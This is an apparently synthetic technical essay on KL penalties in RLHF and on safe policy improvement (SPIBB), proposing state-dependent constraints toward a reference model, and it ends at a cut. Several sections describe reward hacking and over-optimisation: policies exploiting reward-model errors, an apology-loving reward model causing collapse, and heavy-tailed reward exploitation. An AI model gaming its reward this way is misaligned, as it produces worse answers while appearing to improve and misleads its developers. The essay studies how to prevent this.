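# Letting fine-tuned language models depart from a trusted baseline only where evidence is strong

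## What would it mean to depart from a baseline only where evidence is strong?

In alignment fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers fit what people want. Their measures of what people want are imperfect, so they usually keep the model close to a trusted earlier version during training. The common method applies the same restraint to every question. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, have developed a different rule for a related problem. Their rule lets a new strategy differ from the trusted one only where the data support the change. How much of that rule carries over to language models is an open question.

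### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a given state chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, the reward comes when the room is within two degrees of the target, and the policy is the rule for when to turn the heater on.

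A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. So it is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far and whose action is the next token. We can also treat the prompt alone as the state and the whole response as a single action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training on human preferences mostly treats each response as a single action, because people judge whole responses. Treating each token as an action is useful when a policy should differ from another at one word and agree with it everywhere else.

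### The order of training, and which model is the baseline

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues whatever it reads, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns this into a model that answers. Classically, it starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good answers to prompts. They then collect preference data by having the fine-tuned model write two responses to the same prompt and asking a person to mark the better one.

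Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single score. They typically assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard form of this assumption, a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set this pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

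The standard training sequence has since grown longer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, gives it as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities on them. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes a further shift at the leading laboratories, from reward models that output only a score to language models that judge responses against a written rubric. Such a judge is still a learned approximation of what people want, and it can be wrong in ways similar to a reward model.

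The baseline, written π_b, is the trusted policy that training starts from or is compared with. Papers on language models call it the reference model. In the reinforcement learning stage, it is most often the supervised fine-tuned model, though developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning itself. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the reference model carries fluency, a tendency to follow instructions, and a prior over reasonable responses. These are reasons to trust it in general, but they don't prove that it answers any particular prompt well.

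### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each action, take the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the baseline's, then average these logarithms over the actions the new policy takes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree in state *s*. Suppose a prompt allows two responses, an answer and a refusal, and the baseline answers with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. A new policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the baseline had refused only once in a thousand times, the same half-and-half policy would have a divergence of about 2.76. Moving probability onto something the baseline almost never does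 is expensive. (The order of the two policies matters: with their places exchanged, the first figure would be 0.37.)

A KL penalty subtracts β times this quantity from the reward during training. With β at 0.05, the two policies above lose about 0.03 and 0.14 points of reward. The same β applies in every state, which makes the penalty a global constraint. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the fine-tuned policy and the baseline assign, so it would be the same whether annotators had compared an answer with a refusal ten thousand times on prompts of this sort or never.

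### Why a reward model fails far from its data

Developers want this kind of restraint because of over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. Measuring it with human judges is slow and costly, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and optimised a policy against this second model. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score rose, levelled off and then declined.

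*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a failure in which a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy apologised more and more until the training run collapsed. Lambert mentions another, in which policies repeat rare tokens because of a numerical quirk in the reward model.

This happens because a reward model learns from pairs of responses that the fine-tuned model wrote. If that model rarely produces a certain kind of text, the data contain few comparisons of it, and mistakes on it add almost nothing to the reward model's training loss. The reward model will score some unfamiliar responses too low and others too high, and reinforcement learning will favor the ones scored too high.

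More data of the same kind would not fully fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model which cannot represent human preferences exactly will settle on the best fit for the fine-tuned model's responses, which is generally not the best fit for the responses of a policy that has moved away. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, reweighted towards what the current policy writes. In a summarisation test with a one-billion-parameter model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. However, they also moved the penalty's reference point to the more recent policy, and that change alone, with the old reward model, raised the win rate to 67.5%. These results come from single runs, but most of the gain seems to have come from loosening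 the tie to the original baseline, which is a difficulty for any account that treats distance from the baseline as itself the danger.

A reward's reliability can depend on the kind of prompt as well as on distance from the baseline. The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor built for mathematics stayed well calibrated on their main set of problems as the policy changed, meaning that its probabilities roughly matched how often answers were correct. But on problems that the starting model mostly failed, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were.

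The amount of data should also determine how far a policy departs from the baseline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy can usefully move given M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of M, so a hundred times as many comparisons adds only about 4.6 units of divergence. The model also predicts that the gain in reward from more data grows as the square root of log M, which closely fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the KL budget is an average over prompts, so it doesn't determine how much the policy should depart on each one.

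### The proposal

Hospitals face a similar choice when a new treatment does well in a trial. Suppose the trial enrolled 600 adults under 65 with healthy kidneys, and a new dosing schedule beat the old one. A careful hospital switches similar patients to the new schedule but keeps a ninety-year-old with kidney disease on the old one, because the old schedule has a track record and the hospital has no data on which is better for her. Moving every patient a third of the way towards the new dose would be worse, since it would withhold most of the benefit from the well-studied patients and still experiment on her.

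Safe policy improvement formalizes this caution. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) defines its aim as training a policy on already collected data with a high-probability guarantee that it performs better than the policy that collected them. In practice, the guarantees allow the new policy to perform slightly worse. The best-known method, SPIBB, copies the baseline's probabilities wherever there are too few data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) is motivated by settings such as clinical tests and crop management, where the outcome may take years to appear and a bad update could stay in force until then. Often nobody has written down the existing practice as a policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet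 des Combes, 2019) gives pharmaceutical tests and dialogue systems as examples, and estimates the baseline from the data. Developers of language models don't need to estimate it, since they have the baseline model and can compute its probabilities.

For a language model, the proposal is to vary the constraint state by state, so that the model can move further from the baseline on the kinds of prompts that annotators have compared thousands of times, but must stay close to it on prompts and responses that the preference data barely cover.

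### What counts as strong evidence

"Evidence" could mean several things here, and they do not always agree. The simplest is having observed the action many times. If two ninety-year-olds both recovered on the new schedule, the support would be weak, because a schedule that works half the time gives the same result one time in four. Laroche and colleagues saw this problem in a simulated grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed data sometimes produced disastrous policies even when the dataset was large, because the baseline made some moves so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them.

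A reward model can be confident without strong evidence. When it scores one response far above another, it implies a high probability that a person would agree, but that probability comes from the same model whose errors we are worried about. Similarly, a dosing calculator can report a "95% chance of recovery" for a patient unlike anyone in its records. Confidence also depends on how it is measured. When Agnihotri and Kapoor took probabilities directly from the token predictions of the language model underneath their judge, the calibration error was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the judge itself.

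A rule about when to depart from a baseline may also consider how little harm a departure could do. If the new protocol changes only the hour at which patients eat breakfast, the hospital can reasonably try it on the ninety-year-old with no trial data. Low possible harm isn't evidence that the change helps, but it is a reason to require less evidence.

These differences reflect the distinction between uncertainty and risk. Uncertainty means not knowing how good an action is, and the right data reduce it. Risk is the chance and size of a bad outcome, and it remains even when the odds are known exactly. A drug that millions of people have taken, and that kills one in 100,000, carries risk with little uncertainty. An untried rhyme in a birthday poem is uncertain but nearly harmless. Laroche and colleagues note that "safety" in reinforcement learning covers several problems, and they address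 only uncertainty about how the environment works. A method built on their approach will treat a question about drug interactions and a request for a poem alike if their counts in the data are equal, so treating them differently requires a separate judgement about harm.

### No worse on average, or no worse anywhere

The practical question is whether fine-tuning that departs from its baseline only where evidence supports the departure can do better than one KL penalty for every state, and what anyone could promise about the result. There are two promises a reader might want. The usual one in safe policy improvement concerns the average. Write *J* for a policy's expected total reward from the start of a task. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

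$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_b) - \zeta$$

Here ζ is the allowed shortfall, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, for instance because the data happened to be unrepresentative.

A policy can improve on average and still get worse on some kinds of prompt. Suppose 95% of prompts are everyday requests, on which the new policy gains 0.02 points of quality, and 5% concern medication, on which it loses 0.2. The overall change is 0.019 − 0.010, a gain of 0.009. The new policy therefore meets the guarantee even with ζ set to zero, although everyone who asks about medication gets a worse answer than before.

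The stronger promise is that the new policy is no worse than the baseline, up to the allowed shortfall, in each situation separately. This is closer to what a patient would ask of a hospital, but it is much harder to support because gains on everyday requests can no longer offset losses elsewhere. Departing from the baseline on medication questions requires evidence about medication questions, even if the data contain few of them.

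## What does one KL penalty for every state control, and what does it miss?

For a single prompt, the trade-off between reward and divergence has an exact solution, and much of what a KL penalty can and can't do follows from it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt *x* and treat the whole response *y* as one action. Training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}$$

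subject to the probabilities summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

So log π equals log π_b plus *r*/β plus a constant, and the constant is the same for every response. Exponentiating gives

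$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_b(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. In words, multiply the baseline's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

A zero derivative alone doesn't prove a maximum, so *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

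Computing π* exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. Because π* is a reweighting of the baseline's own responses, Aouad and colleagues could approximate it directly in some of their experiments. They drew 8,192 responses to each test prompt from the baseline and weighted each one by the exponential of its scaled score.

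Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_b(B)}{\pi_b(A)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses have equal scores, the penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the baseline. This preserves variety and ordinary fluency where the reward model scores responses equally. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls KL regularisation a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on responses with the top score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) predicts that when many responses tie for the top score, as correct solutions to a problem do, training without the penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

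The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Doubling both leaves it unchanged, so we can't call a β of 0.05 strict or lax without knowing the scale of the reward.

### Same scores, different evidence

A global KL penalty does some of what we want from a state-by-state constraint, because the policy moves further from the baseline in states where the estimated rewards differ more. Suppose the baseline gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B 0.1, and β is 0.5. If the reward model scores B higher than A by 0.1, B's probability rises to 0.12. If the gap is 1, it rises to 0.45, and if the gap is 2, to 0.86.

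Now take two prompts with the same baseline probabilities and the same gap of 1. One asks for a cover letter, where A is formal and B is warmer, and annotators have compared such letters 1,000 times. The other asks whether it is safe to take two uncommon drugs together. There A refers the user to a pharmacist and B answers outright, and the data contain three comparisons. For both prompts,

$$\pi^*(B)=\frac{0.1\times e^{1/0.5}}{0.9+0.1\times e^{1/0.5}}=\frac{0.739}{1.639}\approx 0.45$$

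The formula has no place for the number of comparisons. On the cover letter, 1,000 comparisons narrow the gap to roughly 0.86 to 1.14, and anywhere in that range B should get between 0.38 and 0.52. On the drug question, suppose people in fact prefer the referral 60% of the time. The outright answer would still win at least two of three comparisons 35% of the time. With the true preferences in the formula, B would have dropped to about 0.05. (Three comparisons can't produce a gap of exactly 1 on their own. The reward model gets there by generalising from other prompts, and the three comparisons are too few to check whether it generalised correctly.)

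Raising β doesn't separate the two cases. At β = 2, B gets 0.15 on both prompts, which protects the user asking about drugs but loses most of the improvement to cover letters.

The reward scores would already account for this if each were the average true reward given all the data. Scarce data would then pull the gap towards zero, and a gap that was still 1 would be worth the same on either prompt. Aouad and colleagues use such a proxy in one of their proofs, where a policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward however far the policy moves. But developers normally fit reward models to predict annotators' choices, which makes noisy estimates too extreme. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a correction for scores that equal the true reward plus independent normal noise. The corrected gap is the original gap times the variance of the true gaps, divided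 by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If true gaps have mean zero and variance 1, the cover-letter gap stays at about 1 and the drug gap shrinks to roughly 0.37. The same β would then give B 0.45 on the cover letter and 0.19 on the drug question.

Even perfectly averaged scores wouldn't be enough to guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the baseline, because that also depends on how wrong the estimate could be. Theorists have also proved that KL divergence restrains the policy too weakly when coverage is poor.

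### Where the divergence goes

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms add. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the resulting identity, in which *s*ₜ is the prompt plus the text so far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_b(y\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

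The optimal policy keeps the same form at each token. It multiplies the baseline's probability for a token by exp(*Q*/β) and renormalises, where *Q* is the expected value, after that token, of the final score minus the KL penalty on later tokens.

The sum gives a unit of divergence the same weight wherever it occurs. Suppose the baseline opens its answer to the drug question with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10%, and fine-tuning swaps these figures. The swap adds 1.76 units to the penalty, and the rest of the answer adds nothing if the model continues from each first word as the baseline would. A slight change of style that averages 0.01 units per token adds 5 units over a 500-token answer. Reversing the medical advice is therefore penalized about a third as much as changing the style. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in models that reason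 at length. It separates each decision about what to do next from the 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning that go with it, and estimates that the penalty on the reasoning is about a hundred times larger than the penalty on the decision if the typical change per token is the same.

Reinforcement learning concentrates its changes at a few token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions trained on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, one version had almost the same next-token probabilities as the original at over 98% of positions. The figure was over 83% for another version, trained with a recipe called DAPO that has no KL penalty. The team then replaced a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote, which progressively recovered the gains in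 accuracy. A similarly small number of swaps in the other direction brought the trained model back to the original's level, so a low total divergence can accompany a large change in what a model does. Some of DAPO's changes also overturned predictions the original model had been confident in.

The same is true across prompts. A developer might limit divergence to 0.1 units on average and find that the trained model diverges by 2 units on each of the 5% of prompts about medication and not at all on the rest. Enforcing an average limit amounts to choosing one β for all prompts, so training concentrates divergence where the reward model predicts the largest gain for it. Some of those predicted gains will be large because the reward model is wrong.

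### Token-level and sequence-level penalties

Developers apply the penalty in two ways that look nearly identical in code. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, includes it in the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt, adds the penalty directly to the training loss, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

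Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the gradients of a sequence-level KL penalty in the reward and a token-level one in the loss. The sequence-level penalty counts a token's own divergence and all the divergence that follows against that token, while the token-level penalty counts only its own. Suppose a tuned model opens with a phrase the baseline also uses often, but then continues in a way the baseline never would. The token-level penalty discourages only the strange continuation, whereas the sequence-level penalty also discourages the opening phrase.

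As a result, the token-level loss doesn't give the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The exponential formula describes the optimum of the sequence-level objective, and training with a token-level loss may not reach that optimum. Zhang and Ba still recommend the token-level loss for long reasoning with reliable rewards, where they found the sequence-level penalty didn't help. The choice is less clear when rewards are unreliable, because it may be useful to discourage the first step towards text outside the reward model's training data.

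### What the penalty did in experiments on over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the classic measurements, which used models from the GPT-3 series. Gao and his co-authors used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies, comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*, which samples *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-*n* changes no weights, and its KL divergence from the baseline is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

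With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Each method has its own coefficients, with *a* governing the early gains and *b* the decline. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). The best-of-*n* formula was chosen from data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 units of divergence, and it still held at *n* = 60,000, about 10 units. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so true quality peaked later. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

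Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In runs with a penalty, at several strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would have. At any given distance, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score. According to the paper, this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the penalty's strength, β, determines how far the policy moves but doesn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

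*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that scored responses without reasoning first. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every KL weight tested, from zero to 0.1. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data. They found that the 2022 reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic.

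### Rare and very large errors

How well a KL limit contains a reward model's errors depends on how those errors are distributed. Suppose the errors on the baseline's responses to some prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with divergence *K* from the baseline can then raise the average error by at most σ√(2*K*), by an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use to derive their scaling law. This guarantee is the best argument that a KL penalty controls something important.

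But σ differs between prompts. If it is 0.1 for cover letters and 1 for drug questions, then 0.5 units of divergence allow at most 0.1 points of spurious reward on a cover letter and 1 point on a drug question. Lowering the maximum for the drug question to 0.1 points would require a divergence limit of 0.005 units, which is a hundred times tighter.

For some reward distributions, keeping the KL divergence from the baseline small does not limit the average reward a policy can reach. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the baseline's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as small as you like.

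A policy can raise its average score while barely diverging from the baseline by producing enormous errors very rarely. Suppose the probability of an error above *t* is 1/*t*², so that the baseline produces an error above 10,000 once in a hundred million responses. A policy that produces one once in a thousand responses raises its average score by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.01. A policy that produces an error above a million once in 100,000 responses gains at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00015. If the tail were exponential instead, with probability *e*⁻ᵗ, producing errors above 10,000 once in a thousand responses would require a divergence of about 10.

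This policy answers almost every prompt as the baseline would, so if true quality is light-tailed, it is about as good as the baseline despite its huge score. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A bounded reward rules them out.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for token sequences with unusually high scores but found none worth exploiting, because using the best one in 1% of responses would have added more than 13 units of divergence and raised reward by less than 0.03 points. The heavy-tailed failure is therefore more a risk for future rewards than a problem found in these two models.

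Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens. Weakening the penalty provably raises quality indefinitely if the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. The 2022 gold scores rose and then fell, most likely because the errors weren't independent and grew as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data.

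### What laboratories do now

How developers use the KL penalty depends on how reliable the reward is. DeepSeek kept a KL term when it trained R1 in early 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that covers reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences and still includes a KL term to a reference model. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

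Setting β by domain already makes the constraint vary by state, though only coarsely. Varying it this way makes sense because a program that checks a final answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from the baseline, whereas a learned judge of essays may. However, DeepSeek reports the finding as a result about performance and gives no rule for setting a domain's β from the evidence behind its reward. A domain such as "general tasks" would also contain both our cover letter and our drug question, so both would get the same β.

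Others drop the penalty for tasks with checkable answers. DAPO did so in 2025, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, lists a KL coefficient of zero. There is no consensus, though. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* cites other work in which a carefully designed KL term improved both reasoning and stability. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term made GRPO collapse in controlled tests where reward came only at the end. That term penalized distance from the recent policy that had generated the data, so the result is evidence about keeping updates small, not about staying close to an original baseline.

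PPO and GRPO still restrain a policy when β is zero, because they clip each update, which removes the incentive to move far from the recent policy in one step. In the 2022 experiments, clipping slowed the drift from the starting point as a side effect. It also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though the researchers couldn't explain why.

DeepSeek has since changed how it uses the KL divergence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still trains specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those of earlier work, but replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. The final model minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences to more than ten specialists, so that it follows the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. This pulls the model towards policies that have already moved away from their baseline, so any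 caution about unreliable rewards has to be applied earlier, when the specialists are trained.

### Why one penalty remains the default

A single β is easy to use. Zhang and Ba note that the sequence-level version only requires adding the difference between the two models' log-probabilities to the reward for each response. The extra computation is one pass of the frozen baseline over text the policy has already written.

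Even so, developers have made mistakes with the KL penalty. Differentiating GRPO's original estimator of the KL divergence gave the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the estimator because it could give unbounded weight to tokens that the new policy had made very unlikely. A method with more parts would have more places where such errors could occur.

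The larger advantage of a global penalty is that it needs no estimate of uncertainty. To treat the drug question differently from the cover letter, a developer must measure how much evidence the data provide about each, even though the same prompt may never recur word for word. If that measure is wrong, a state-by-state constraint could loosen where it should tighten and do worse than a uniform β. The case for varying the constraint therefore depends on a reliable measure of evidence. In small problems, where the same states recur, a developer can get one by counting how often each state appears in the data.

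## How does safe policy improvement decide where to depart?

SPIBB may change the baseline's probability for an action in a given state only if the data contain that action in that state at least N times. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 blog post about the method, summarizes the rule as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it". Researchers chose this simple rule because more exact formulations were either too hard to compute or so strict that they almost never allowed a change.

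### Learning without further trials

The method assumes a Markov decision process. In each state, an action earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and later rewards count for less. The learner has the baseline and a record of the state, action, reward and next state at every step while the baseline ran. It has no access to the true probabilities or rewards, and it can't collect more data.

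The ordinary approach is to build a model of the environment from the record. For each state-action pair, the model uses the average reward and the fraction of times each next state followed. Training then finds the policy that would earn the most reward if this model were exact. Simão and colleagues note that when the number of states is finite, standard offline algorithms all arrive at this policy, so a better algorithm of the same kind wouldn't avoid the policy's failures.

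### Why rarely tried actions look good

As with the two ninety-year-old patients, an action that works half the time has a one in four chance of a perfect record after two attempts. Training picks the action with the highest estimate, so the risk of picking one that was merely lucky grows with the number of such actions. With ten of them, each tried twice, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 94%. The model also overvalues every earlier state from which the lucky action can be reached, so the new policy steers towards that action.

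The simulated grid that Laroche and colleagues used shows how this happens. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 5×5 grid, earns 100 points for reaching the top right, and loses 10 whenever it hits a wall. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. If the data contain only one step towards a wall, there is therefore a 25% chance that the agent missed the wall and the move appears to carry no penalty.

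Collecting more data doesn't quickly solve the problem. The researchers gathered 12 million trajectories (complete runs from start to finish) with a good baseline, and some state-action pairs still appeared only once every few million trajectories, or never. At first, more data even made the results worse. Policies trained on 10 trajectories did better on average than policies trained on 1,000, probably because the number of wall-bound moves observed exactly once peaks at around 1,000 trajectories. With only 10, most of those moves are missing from the data, and the trained policy avoided them because the researchers had given missing pairs the lowest possible value. When they gave missing pairs a high value or zero instead, the results were awful.

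### Asking for improvement in every plausible environment

One way to build in caution is the percentile criterion, which goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Laroche and colleagues adapted it to safe policy improvement. Many environments *M* could have produced the data, some more probably than others. The criterion looks for the policy with the highest average performance across them, subject to

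$$\Pr_M\big(J(\pi,M)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b,M)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

If δ is 0.05, the environments where the new policy falls more than ζ short of the baseline can have a total probability of at most 5%. This is very close to what a cautious developer would want, but solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, replaced the probabilities with a set Ξ of plausible environments. An environment belongs to the set if its transition probabilities are close enough to the observed frequencies, and the permitted distance shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. They then looked for the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the baseline:

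$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\Xi}\ \big[J(\pi,M)-J(\pi_b,M)\big]$$

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in the set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The formula compares both policies in the same environment, which can change whether a new policy is accepted. In one of the paper's examples, the new policy makes a better choice in a first state that the data cover well. Both policies then pass through a second state where the outcome is very uncertain. In one plausible environment the new policy earns 11 and the baseline earns 10, and in the other they earn −9 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both environments, but a common safety test would reject it because the test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, +10.

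The hard part is finding the worst environment, which has to hurt the new policy while helping the baseline. Both policies pass through many of the same states, so the worst outcome at one state depends on what happens at all the others. Petrik and his co-authors proved that this step is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy. Their practical algorithm assumes that the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, which makes the step easy because the baseline's performance is then a constant. In a simulation of customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, the algorithm clearly beat the alternatives when data were scarce. Laroche and colleagues call the assumption hazardous, and it is least believable for actions that the baseline rarely takes.

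Another family of methods, high-confidence policy improvement, holds out some data for testing. In the version that Laroche and colleagues implemented, the algorithm trains a new policy on part of the data and blends it with the baseline in steps of 10%. It then uses the remaining data to find the blend with the best lower bound on performance. Each blend mixes the two policies in the same proportion in every state, so the method shares the weakness of a global KL penalty. The tests are also hard to pass. On the grid, the best compromise required lowering the confidence level to 10%, and no new policy trained on fewer than 50,000 trajectories passed a test based on the worst plausible environment.

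### The SPIBB procedure

SPIBB avoids both the search for a worst environment and the final test. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the practical alternative to the robust formulation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Count how many times each state-action pair appears in the data.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N observations as uncertain.
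3. Build the usual model of the environment from the data.
4. Starting from the baseline, use the model to estimate the value of each action, assuming that the current policy chooses all later actions.
5. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every uncertain action, and give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

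In symbols, the update in step 5 is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_b(a\mid s) & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is uncertain}\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{a' \text{ well observed}}\pi_b(a'\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the best well-observed action}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The repetition matters because an action's value depends on what the policy does next. A move towards a state becomes more valuable once the policy has learned to act well there. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the same loop, known as policy iteration. Laroche and colleagues proved that it converges to the policy with the highest estimated performance among those that copy the baseline at uncertain pairs. They also proved a bound on how far this policy can fall short of the baseline. On small problems, the procedure takes hardly more computation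 than ordinary training.

Uncertain actions still affect the result, because an inflated estimate for one raises the apparent value of its state and of the moves that lead there. However, the estimate is weighted by the baseline's probability of taking that action, which is usually small when the action is rare in the data.

### One state worked through

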